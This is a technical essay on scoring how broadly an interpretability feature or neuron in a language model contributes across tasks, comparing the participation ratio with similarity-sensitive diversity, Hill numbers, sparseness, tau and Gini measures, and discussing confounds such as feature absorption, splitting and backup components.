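Grouping forces a researcher to treat two tasks as either the same kind or entirely different. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, developed an alternative for ecology, where a meadow with six kinds of grass would otherwise count as being as diverse as one with six very different plants. Their method assigns each pair of types a similarity Z_ij between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). Applied to tasks, the version that corresponds to the participation ratio is

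D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j

where p_i and p_j are the feature's shares on tasks i and j, and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each task paired with itself. In terms of the ticket draw, the denominator is the average similarity of the two tasks drawn, while the participation ratio uses the chance that they are the same task. If different tasks have a similarity of 0, the two measures are equal.

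For the arithmetic feature, each of the five shares is 0.2, so each ordered pair of tasks contributes 0.04 times its similarity. The five tasks paired with themselves contribute 5 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.20. The other 20 ordered pairs contribute 20 × 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.64. The total is 0.84, so D = 1/0.84, or about 1.19.

For k equally important tasks with the same similarity z between every pair, D = k / [1 + (k − 1)z]. D approaches 1/z as k grows, so even a thousand variants with a similarity of 0.8 could not raise the score above 1.25.

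Leinster and Cobbold prove several properties that make D a reasonable replacement for the participation ratio. D lies between 1 and the number of types, merging two identical types leaves it unchanged, and raising any similarity can't increase it. Splitting a type into two very similar ones changes it only slightly. In one example, three species have shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, and biologists reclassify the most common one as two equally common species. The participation ratio rises from 2.17 to 3.57. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, D is 2.26.

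Correcting for similarity can reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. By the participation ratio, the canopy has 3.68 effective species and the understorey 3.21. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy has 2.43 effective species and the understorey 2.84.

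When task families differ in size, a feature that serves every task equally can fall well below the maximum similarity-sensitive score. The scoring accounts for the likeness between variants but still adds up their shares, so the feature that serves all ten tasks equally scores only 3.85. The maximum for this set is 6.19, reached when only 19% of the importance falls on arithmetic. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, show that an even profile generally doesn't maximise diversity once similarities count. In a pond with two similar species of frog and one of newt, for instance, diversity is highest when newts make up more than a third of the animals. To express a similarity-sensitive score as a fraction, a researcher therefore has to divide it by the maximum for that task set, not by T.

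### Where the similarities should come from

The researcher chooses how to measure similarity, because the formula doesn't define it. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes the result as an effective number of functional groups, lineages or genetic sequences, depending on that choice. Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective because it depends on which characteristics someone considers important.

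The simplest source of similarity values is a classification made before the experiment. Leinster and Meckes give an example in which different species have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a genus, 0.5 if they share only a family, and 0 otherwise. Tasks could have a similarity of 0.8 if they differ only in format and 0.5 if they share only a domain. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes a more detailed method, in which the similarity of two species is the fraction of listed traits on which they agree. For tasks, the traits might include whether the prompt contains numbers or requires several steps of reasoning. These values are partly arbitrary, so a researcher should check whether the conclusions hold with other values. With a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the five variants count as 1.67 tasks.

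Similarity between prompts is easier to calculate, but it may reflect wording more than the skill a task requires. Han and colleagues clustered tasks and measured how well the clusters matched their four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clusters based on shared neurons scored 0.78. Clusters based on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as lists of numbers, scored 0.39, and those based on word counts scored 0.12.

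Measuring the similarity between tasks by the neurons or features they share would be circular. A feature that serves two tasks makes those tasks look more similar, which lowers the feature's own score. Suppose a feature is equally important to four tasks. If the tasks share almost no other features, their similarity is close to 0 and the feature scores about 4. If each pair of tasks shares half of its features, the score is 1.6. In a model where every feature served every task, all similarities would be 1 and every feature would score 1, the same as a feature that serves only one task.

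Leaving the scored feature out of the calculation barely helps, because thousands of others still determine the similarities. Taking the similarities from another model helps only partly, since similar models may share features between the same tasks. Shared features are a suitable measure only for counting the separate mechanisms a feature contributes to. Even then, the scale is a problem. The formal reasoning tasks in Han and colleagues' study shared an average of 14.2% of their most important neurons. If this were used as the similarity, a feature that served all 20 tasks equally would still score 5.4.

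### Translation features in a small model

Related tasks share features in practice. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied how Gemma-1 2B infers a task from examples. For instance, given "hot → cold" and "big → small", the model has to continue "fast →" with "slow". Their 23 tasks included antonyms, capital cities, verb tenses and six kinds of translation.

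To find SAE features that represent the task itself, they first averaged the model's activations at the arrows for each task and searched for a small set of features that could reproduce the average's effect. They then tested each selected feature on 32 word pairs from each task, adding its direction at the arrow in prompts without examples and measuring how much the loss on the right answer fell.

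Most features helped with exactly one task. The main exceptions were translation features, which helped at least partly with other translation tasks. The team suggests that the model has a common translation mechanism and represents the language separately. A feature that helped equally with all six translation tasks would have a participation ratio of 6, while an antonym feature would score 1. If the set included only one translation task, both features would score 1.

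The published heatmap can't show how narrow the features are, because the team rescaled the effects within each task and set values below 0.2 to zero. A feature with a value of 1 on one task and 0.19 on each of the other 22 would appear to drive only one task, although its participation ratio would be about 15. Calculating the ratio requires the unfiltered results, which the team also published.

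Adding a feature tests whether it can promote a task, but not whether the task requires it. When the team subtracted features from prompts with examples, the effects were much less specific to individual tasks, though some of the damage may have come from interventions that were too strong. In a separate test, they removed the most important features for one task until only 30% of the performance attributable to the model's features in the studied layers remained. Performance on other tasks fell little, except on closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. This test again measured the effect of groups of features, not individual ones.

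### Neurons tested inside and outside their domain

Han and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They selected each task's top neurons with attribution patching, then ablated them on each of the other tasks by replacing their values with those from the other problem in the pair. This gave 2,070 combinations of source and target tasks.

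The average accuracy loss of 25.9% within domains depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because 380 of the 580 combinations come from formal reasoning. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1%.

The same imbalance would affect a participation ratio. The table uses the average losses for each domain to estimate the score of a typical set of neurons. This estimate assumes that a set harms all other tasks in its own domain equally, and all tasks outside that domain equally. Real profiles are less even, so the scores over tasks are probably too high.

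| Source of neurons | Loss within domain | Loss outside domain | PR over 45 target tasks | PR over four domain averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.46% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 23.9 | 1.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 29.5 | 2.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 29.0 | 2.6 |

The formal reasoning neurons look nearly three times as broad as the language neurons when each task counts separately, but most of this difference disappears when each domain counts once. The physical reasoning neurons still look fairly broad, because their small effects on 37 outside tasks add up to more than their large effects on eight tasks in their own domain. The score for the social reasoning neurons is especially uncertain, because the difference between losses inside and outside their domain was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

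The tasks can also be grouped by prompt format instead of domain. Seven physical reasoning tasks and three social reasoning tasks use prompts with two worked examples followed by a new case. A feature that helps the model follow this format could affect all ten tasks, in two domains, without contributing to physical or social reasoning.

### Leaving tasks out

A leave-one-task-out check shows how much a score depends on any single task. The researcher recalculates the participation ratio with each task removed in turn. For the feature with one effect of 10 and nine effects of 1, removing the large effect raises the score from 3.31 to 9, while removing a small one lowers it to 3, so the original score depends mainly on the task with the large effect.

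This sensitivity is common in ecological data. Alroy (2025), in *Does Evenness Even Exist?*, removed the most common species from each of 2,580 species inventories and found that this severely distorted 1/Σp². Alroy also resampled the species in each inventory at random, allowing repeats, and the score rose in 63.9% of cases. A dominant species would explain this rise, because it appears exactly once in only about 37% of resamples, and either omitting or repeating it tends to make the profile more even. Resampling tasks would have the same bias, so leaving tasks out one at a time is easier to interpret.

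Removing one task at a time doesn't detect duplicates. The arithmetic feature's score would fall from 5 to 4 whichever variant the researcher removed, so the score would look stable. Removing the whole family leaves no effects, which exposes the duplication. Han and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-2, which could do their language tasks but very little of the reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 2.67 times as many important neurons as tasks in different domains. This ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks, but stayed at 2.70 or higher when any other domain was removed. The apparent division into domains therefore came mainly from language.

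Held-out tasks provide a stronger test because they show whether a score predicts anything beyond the tasks used to calculate it. A researcher could score features on some task families, choose features with high and low participation ratios but similar total importance, and ablate them on the remaining families. If the ratio measures generality, the high-scoring features should affect more of the new tasks. Using held-out tasks also guards against selecting features whose scores are high by chance.

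The held-out tasks need to come from different families than the scored tasks. If a researcher scores the arithmetic feature on four arithmetic variants, it will probably affect the fifth too, but that doesn't show whether it affects translation. New prompts from the same task are an even weaker test. Kharlapenko and colleagues used them to check their circuits, which shows that the results don't depend on particular examples but not that they extend to other tasks. Han and colleagues' design is closer to what is needed, because the target task always differs from the task used to select the neurons. But it tests groups of neurons selected for one task, and nobody appears to have tested whether an individual feature's participation ratio predicts its effects on new families.

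## When the score misjudges how general a feature's function is

The participation ratio can misjudge generality even when the measured effects are accurate and the task families are balanced. It measures how many tasks the model performs worse on without a feature, but a general feature must also do the same job in each of those tasks. A feature can therefore score high without having a general function. A feature with a general function can also score low if the dictionary splits that function among several features or if other parts of the model compensate after the ablation.

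### Machinery that every task needs

Some of what a model has to do to answer a question has little to do with the question itself, such as tracking the positions of words and following the answer format. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to the start-of-text token when they have no useful information to move, a pattern known as an attention sink. Removing a feature that supports any of these processes could harm arithmetic, translation and code about equally, which would give the feature a score near the maximum.

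Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this kind of overlap in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, logical expressions, sentences like the one about Mary and the milk, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of every attention head and MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples, then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

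Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second way of estimating effects, the difference was 5.4 points. Even the circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, shared many MLP blocks. Mean ablation gave similar results.

A component can affect many tasks even if it appears in only one task's circuit. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were absent from another's, the ablation usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Comparing lists of important components therefore can't replace measuring each component's effect on every task.

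In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the start-of-text token, so it behaves as an attention sink. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, often to the digits in addition problems and the names in sentences. The third divided its attention between the start-of-text token and the prompt, where it attended more to the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.

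If each of the three heads were about equally important to all six tasks, all three would score close to 6. But the head that attends to digits and names might carry out a retrieval step that the tasks share, while the head that attends to answer labels might only support a format. The evidence can't settle this, because it consists of attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, and the team ablated whole circuits, not these heads individually.

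Whether a component shared by many tasks counts as general depends on the question being asked. An attention sink performs one function for many tasks, and Li and Subramani suggest that reusing components could help models generalise. But someone trying to explain why training on mathematics improves answers about science is probably not looking for an attention sink.

One check is to add a control task that keeps the format but removes the skill, such as a multiple-choice question whose prompt states the correct label. If ablating the feature hurts performance on this task as much as on the real ones, the feature probably supports the format. The researcher can also ask the original questions without answer options and see whether the effect remains. Neither test rules out that the feature supports a process every prompt needs, such as tracking positions, because any control task would need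 it too.

SAE features were more specific than whole components. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own circuit of features eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour questions and both sets of science questions. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. But the participation ratio would hardly reflect this specificity. If removing a circuit eliminated 60% of the accuracy on its own task and 28% on each of three others, the circuit would score 3.5 out of 4.

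### Words that several tasks have in common

Worked solutions in mathematics, science and law all contain words such as "therefore" and "wait". A feature that responds to one of these words can fire in all three subjects, and removing it may change the answers in all of them.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that researchers might label as reasoning features because they fire more strongly on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. This made 45% to 90% of the features fire significantly more, depending on the combination.

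These percentages include weak effects. The team also inserted words in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes a positive result more likely. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had shown little response to inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate it, and paraphrased worked solutions to reduce its activation to nearly zero. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so the strength of this result depends on how often the same procedure would reject features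 whose meaning nobody disputes.

These tests measure activity, not causal importance. A feature that fires on "wait" might cause the model to recheck its work, which would be a general function with a simple trigger. But the results weaken the case by Shi, Han and colleagues that certain features are task-agnostic, because they selected those features for firing more strongly on five benchmarks, and the answers to all five might contain the same phrases.

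The corresponding check for a participation ratio is to rewrite the prompts without the suspected words, insert the words into tasks that lack them, and measure the effects again. If the feature becomes less important where the words were removed and more important where they were added, its high score reflects a cue that the tasks share. But rewriting a prompt can also change how the model approaches the problem, so a lower score doesn't prove that the feature only detected words.

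Ma and colleagues also added each of three top features to the model's activations at twice its maximum strength. Accuracy on a hard science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding a feature this strongly can disrupt the model whatever the feature normally does, so the losses are weak evidence about the features' function.

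### Damage from abnormal activations

Removing a feature can cause the same kind of disruption. Zero is a normal value for most SAE features, but zeroing one can still produce an activation that the model doesn't normally encounter. The later layers may then perform badly on all the tasks, which will make the feature seem to drive every task.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes how this happens. In the middle layers of the ten models it covers, a few extreme values are so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lies along a single direction. An SAE can represent this direction with one feature, or with several features that each point partly along it, as long as their components in other directions cancel.

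For example, the features (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0), which lies entirely along the first direction. Removing the second feature leaves (1, 0.5), which halves the original signal and introduces a component of 0.5 along the second direction.

The researchers trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points to see how common such features are. They ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, then checked whether another run had learned a feature with a similar direction. In five models, 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. The most important features were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models and more reproducible in the two Gemma models.

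Next, they removed only the sideways part of each top feature and kept the part along the dominant direction. In the four models they tested, the average damage was 88% to 100% of that from removing the whole feature. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking the cancellation, not from losing the dominant signal.

The study measured importance on general text, so it doesn't provide participation ratios over tasks. But extreme values often occur at the start-of-text token, which can appear in prompts for any task, so features that represent these values could easily have large effects on many tasks.

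A simple check is to look for the feature in another SAE trained on the same activations. A researcher can also exclude features that point noticeably along the dominant direction. Doing so removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features then recurred across runs. In GPT-2, the average rise in loss from removing one of the top 50 features fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so the large effects had come mainly from features that failed to recur.

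Resample ablation is a less reliable remedy. In GPT-2, 83% of the top features recurred when the researchers used positive replacement values only where the feature fired, but just 4% recurred when they made replacements at every token. In Pythia-1.4B, even the more successful method reached only 27.5%.

A feature can recur in every run and still only detect a particular word, so reproducibility doesn't show that its function is general. Features that don't recur may still be meaningful, because another SAE may have divided the same information differently.

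### Several roles in one unit

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that helps with addition in one role and with French in another scores 2 if both effects are equally large. A neuron that performs a single function for both tasks also scores 2 if its effects on them are equal.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher can compare what activates the feature in each task, which later components respond to it, and which answers it makes more likely. A more direct test is to copy the feature's value from a prompt in one task into a prompt in the other. If the feature represents a number, copying its value from an addition problem into a unit conversion should change the number used in the conversion. The researcher still has to decide how similar two uses must be to count as one function. Finding the opposite of "hot" and reversing "true"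 could be one function or two, depending on how one describes them.

The unit being scored may also be a poor choice. A network might store the information for task A in a signal a and the information for task B in a separate signal b, while its two neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Setting either neuron to zero halves the signal that each task needs. If performance falls in proportion, each neuron scores 2. But in the same network, ablating the direction for a or the direction for b affects only one task, so each direction scores 1.

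*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports this pattern in networks that perform 11 simple cognitive tasks. The networks have 256 units. Some use softplus, which is always positive, to turn a unit's input into its output, and others use tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1.

Their main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network points away from a stimulus, and in the other, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. For each unit, they calculated the fractional task variance:

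F = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A and V_B are the variances of the unit's activity across trials of the two tasks. F is 1 if the unit varies only on task A, −1 if it varies only on task B, and 0 if it varies equally on both. The unit's shares of variance are (1 + F)/2 and (1 − F)/2, so the participation ratio of its variances is 2 / (1 + F²).

Saha and colleagues counted a unit as specialised if F was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance is more than three times as large on one task as on the other and its participation ratio is below 1.6. By this standard, 74% of units were specialised in the softplus networks and 30% in the tanh networks. These figures, like firing rates, describe only the units' activity.

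The team then searched for a separate subspace, or group of directions, for each task. They ablated each subspace and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task (the intended loss) and on the other task (the unintended loss). Their index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended loss, with negative results counted as zero. An index of 0.47 therefore means that both intended losses were at least 47 percentage points larger than either unintended loss.

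| What they ablated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks showed no separation between tasks in single units, but the tasks occupied fairly separate subspaces. A participation ratio computed for each unit could therefore make many units look general-purpose, although much of the networks' computation is specialised.

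With enough freedom to choose directions, the search might have created a false separation. To test this, Saha and colleagues used ten other networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The index averaged 0.26 for the learned subspaces, 0.001 for random ones with the same amount of stretching, and 0.01 when the team shuffled the correct answers during the search. In the 11-task networks, pairs of tasks that share a computation also stayed together. For example, the index was at most 0.052 for the pair that compares two stimuli with and without a delay between them.

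The method can therefore help distinguish unrelated roles from a shared function, but a failed search doesn't prove that the function is shared, because the search may have missed the right directions. Saha and colleagues separated only two functions at a time. In language models, they tested whether subspaces for grammar and meaning retrieved the right kinds of sentences, not whether ablating those subspaces affected different tasks.

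### One function split into several features

An SAE's features can also be too narrow. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B had two features for words starting with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to produce narrower features as the dictionary grows.

Splitting a feature lowers the participation ratio only if the split follows task boundaries. If every task contains lowercase and uppercase words in the same proportions, both L features can still affect all the tasks. But if a feature for carrying digits splits into separate versions for addition, unit conversion and code, each version scores 1, although the original feature would have scored 3.

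The split can be much less tidy. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations for sentences like the one about Mary and the milk. For concepts with only two values, such as which of two names comes first, the SAEs tended to learn far more than two features, often with no clear interpretation.

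The features that matter can change from one example to the next. In Li and Subramani's study of Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of the most important features for a typical example were in the task's circuit. For the sentences with names, ablating the 256 features in the circuit left accuracy at 100%. But removing the most important features for each sentence lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. A feature may therefore have little effect on a task on average but belong to a group that the task requires.

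Ablating related features together can reveal the function they share. If removing all three digit-carrying features harms addition, unit conversion and code equally, the group scores 3. But three unrelated features that each drive one of those tasks could also score 3 as a group, so a researcher needs a reason to group features other than their task profiles, such as similar directions or effects on the same later components.

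Another check is to score a smaller dictionary. If it has one feature in place of the three and that feature affects all three tasks, the split was probably caused by dictionary size. However, a small dictionary may merge separate functions, and no single size is correct in general.

### General features absorbed by specific ones

Chanin and colleagues also found that a general feature can stay inactive where a specific one fires, which they call feature absorption. An SAE is trained to use few features at a time. It could represent the word "short" with two features, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". But it can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive.

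In an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". The feature for "short" was only a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name the right first letter, but ablation had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

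A toy experiment showed that a hierarchy is enough to cause absorption. An SAE with four features perfectly recovered four directions when they occurred independently. When one direction occurred only together with a second, the SAE merged the two into one feature, and the separate feature for the second direction stopped firing whenever both were present.

The effect of absorption on a participation ratio depends on how the absorption is spread across tasks. If a function serves ten tasks equally and specific features absorb it completely in six of them, the general feature scores 4. If they instead absorb half of it in every task, the score stays at 10.

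To check for absorption, a researcher can train a probe to find the concept's direction, remove that direction from the whole activation and measure the effect on each task. If the direction has a much higher score than the feature, specific features may have absorbed part of the general feature's function. This check requires labelled examples of the concept, and the probe may find a direction that the model doesn't use. In Saha and colleagues' networks for motion and colour, the single directions that best predicted the two quantities accounted for about 77% and 76% of their variation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

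Rescoring in another dictionary is weaker evidence here, because Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. It was more common in SAEs that were larger or used fewer features at a time. Their measure probably underestimates how common absorption is, since it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single specific feature dominates.

A general function may also be missing from the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues found that when two concepts mattered for a task, their SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger signal, even if the difference was slight. The reference dictionaries they built from labelled examples can expose such gaps, but only for concepts that someone has thought to label.

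### Backup components

Other parts of the model can hide a feature's importance by compensating for its loss. The sentences about Mary and the milk are a well-known example. Makelov and colleagues explain that GPT-2 small completes them with the help of name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. If a researcher ablates these heads, other heads that normally contribute little copy the name instead.

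When a researcher ablates one SAE feature, the measured effect can be smaller than the feature's normal contribution, because other features may already carry the same information or later layers may compensate for the change.

As with absorption, recovery by later layers changes the score only if it is uneven across tasks. If a feature normally contributes 5 points of accuracy to each of six tasks, and later layers recover 4.5 of those points on four of them, the measured effects are 5, 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The score is 2.8 instead of 6.

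One check is to ablate the suspected backup first and then measure how much further damage removing the feature causes. Another is to hold the later components at their original values during the ablation, so that they can't compensate. This isolates the feature's direct effect on the output, but it leaves out any function the feature performs through those components.

The original score of 2.8 still correctly measures how many tasks would suffer if the feature were removed. The adjusted score better reflects what the feature contributes while the model is intact. But removing several components at once is more likely to produce abnormal activations, and the adjusted score may be low only because the researcher hasn't found all the backups.

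## Comparison with other measures of breadth and concentration

The participation ratio squares a feature's shares before adding them up. Researchers in ecology, genetics, economics and neuroscience summarise similar lists of shares in other ways, and some of their measures rank two features differently by breadth than the ratio does. Profiles B and C from the ten-task example are useful test cases because their ratios are close. B has three equal effects and a ratio of 3, while C has one large effect and nine small ones and a ratio of 3.31.

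### A family of effective numbers

Squaring is one choice among many. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula for Hill numbers, which ecologists use as effective numbers of species. For a feature's shares, it becomes

D_q = (Σp_t^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum includes only tasks with a share above zero, and the order q can be any non-negative number. At order 0, every term is 1, so the result is the number of tasks on which the feature has any effect. At order 2, the result is the participation ratio. The formula is undefined at order 1, where the exponent would be 1/0, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches exp(−Σp_t ln p_t), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1/p_max, the reciprocal of the largest share. *Entropy and Diversity* links this reciprocal to an older ecological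 measure, the Berger–Parker index.

For profile B, all four orders give 3, because they agree whenever the non-zero effects are equal. For profile C, they give 10, 5.66, 3.31 and 1.9, so the same feature can appear to drive all ten tasks equally or fewer than two, depending on the order.

The Hill numbers differ because each order uses a different kind of average. In profile C, the large task has a share of 53%, and if every task had that share there would be 1.9 tasks. Each small task has a share of 5.3%, which corresponds to 19 tasks. Every Hill number is an average of 1.9 and 19, with weights of 53% and 47%. Order 0 uses the arithmetic mean, which is 10. Order 1 uses the geometric mean and order 2 the harmonic mean, which are progressively closer to 1.9. At infinite order, the Hill number is 1.9.

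Small effects therefore count for less as the order increases. In profile C, the nine small tasks make up 90% of the sum Σp_t^q at order 0, 47% at order 1, 8% at order 2 and 0.9% at order 3. *Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) describes the order as a measure of insensitivity to rare species.

Higher orders are less sensitive to small effects, which is useful when those effects are mostly noise but hides them when they are real. For the noisy specialist with one real effect of 10 among fifty tasks, the true value is 1 at every order, but the typical measured values are 50 at order 0, 29 at order 1, 16 at order 2 and 5 at infinite order.

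Duplicating every task doubles all Hill numbers, just as it doubles the participation ratio. Physicists often work with the logarithms of Hill numbers, which *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) identifies as Rényi entropies. The same duplication raises each Rényi entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69.

Instead of choosing one order, ecologists can plot the Hill number against order to get a biodiversity profile. For a feature, a level line means the affected tasks have equal shares, and a steep fall means a few large effects and many small ones. The line for profile B is level at 3, while the line for profile C falls from 10 to 1.9. Plotting every feature in a large dictionary would be impractical, but orders 1 and 2 are enough to separate B from C.

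### Sparseness scores that contain the same ratio

Neuroscientists often ask whether a neuron responds to many stimuli or only a few. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* answers this with a measure from Treves and Rolls:

a = (Σr_i / n)² / (Σr_i² / n)

Here r_i is the neuron's firing rate for stimulus i, and n is the number of stimuli. Simplifying gives (Σr_i)² / (nΣr_i²), which is the participation ratio of the firing rates divided by n. The measure becomes PR/T when tasks replace stimuli and causal importances replace firing rates. The advantages listed for this measure also apply to the participation ratio. It works for graded responses as well as on-off ones, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of their distribution.

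The Treves–Rolls measure is low for a sparse neuron, which can cause confusion. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* therefore uses 1 − PR/T, which rises as responses become more selective. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a version from Vinje and Gallant that also rises with selectivity but is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For T tasks, it is (T − PR)/(T − 1).

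Both papers apply their formula to one neuron's responses across many stimuli, called lifetime sparseness, and to many neurons' responses to one stimulus, called population sparseness. These are like a row and a column of the importance table, respectively. The word "sparseness" alone doesn't show which one a study measured.

Hoyer's measure is another relative. It is one of fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compare, and it equals

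(√T − √PR) / (√T − 1)

On a fixed task set, all these scores rank features in exactly the reverse order of the participation ratio. A result that holds for both the participation ratio and Hoyer's measure is therefore no more robust than one that holds for either alone.

The participation ratio and Hoyer's measure agree on which of two features is broader, but their averages over many features can disagree. Suppose that half of the features in one layer have a participation ratio of 1 and half have 9, while every feature in a second layer has 4.5. The first layer is broader by the average participation ratio, 5 against 4.5. But with ten tasks, it is also more concentrated by the average Hoyer score, 0.54 against 0.48. This happens because Hoyer's measure depends on the square root of the participation ratio, which reduces the effect of very broad features on the average.

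### Scores based on the largest effect

Geneticists ask whether a gene is active in many tissues or only a few. A common measure is tau, which *An integrative atlas of chicken long non-coding genes and their annotations* calculates by dividing each tissue's value by the largest one. Applied to a feature's importances, the formula is

τ = Σ(1 − I_t / I_max) / (T − 1)

Tau is 0 if all effects are equal and 1 if only one task has an effect. The sum simplifies to T − 1/p_max, so tau rescales the Hill number of infinite order. Two features with the same largest share therefore have the same tau. Profile B scores 0.78 and profile C scores 0.90, so tau ranks C as the narrower feature, although C has a slightly higher participation ratio.

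Researchers often turn tau into a yes-or-no label, but they use different thresholds. The chicken atlas requires at least 0.95, while *A Pan-Cancer Analysis of microRNA Tissue Specificity and Its Association with Dysregulation* requires more than 0.8. Profile C would count as specific under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The microRNA study also adds 1 to each expression value and takes the logarithm before calculating tau. This step is common for gene expression, where values range widely, but it would be a poor choice for a feature's importances. It would lower profile C's tau from 0.90 to 0.71, below profile B's 0.78, and it would make the score change when every effect is multiplied by the same number.

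Image researchers have used a similar score called the class selectivity index. It compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average activity over all other classes, μ_rest:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

When computed from causal importances instead of activity, the index equals τ/(2 − τ), so it ranks features in the same order as τ. Profile B scores 0.64 and profile C scores 0.82. For two tasks, when computed from variances, the index equals the absolute value of the fractional task variance that Saha and colleagues used.

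The selectivity index usually describes a unit's activity, and it proved a poor guide to the unit's importance. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) review experiments that ablated single units in image classifiers. A unit's class selectivity had little relationship with how much overall accuracy fell. A later analysis measured the largest drop in accuracy on any single class, which is a fairer test because a specialist may matter for only one class. The correlation between selectivity and this drop was statistically significant but weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

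### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income or wealth. For a feature, one sorts the importances from smallest to largest, writes I_(k) for the one in position k, and calculates

Gini = 1 − 2Σ [I_(k) / ΣI] × [(T − k + ½) / T]

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all effects are equal and 1 − 1/T if only one task has an effect. Hurley and Rickard also describe it using a curve that shows what percentage of the total importance belongs to the least affected 10% of tasks, the least affected 20%, and so on. If all effects are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this diagonal and the actual curve.

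The Gini coefficient clearly separates profile B (0.70) from profile C (0.43), although their participation ratios are almost the same. The seven least affected tasks in profile B have none of the importance, while the nine least affected tasks in profile C together have 47% of it.

The quantity T × (1 − Gini) makes the comparison easier because it behaves like an effective number. It equals k for k equal effects. Duplicating every task doubles it, and adding a task with no effect leaves it unchanged. Profile B scores 3 and profile C scores 5.74, which is close to C's 5.66 at order 1. The Gini coefficient separates the profiles because it gives small effects more weight than the participation ratio does.

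The Gini coefficient can also be the same for two features whose participation ratios differ. A feature with one effect of 36 and nine effects of 1 has a Gini coefficient of 0.70, the same as profile B. But one task accounts for 80% of its importance, and its participation ratio is 1.55, about half of B's.

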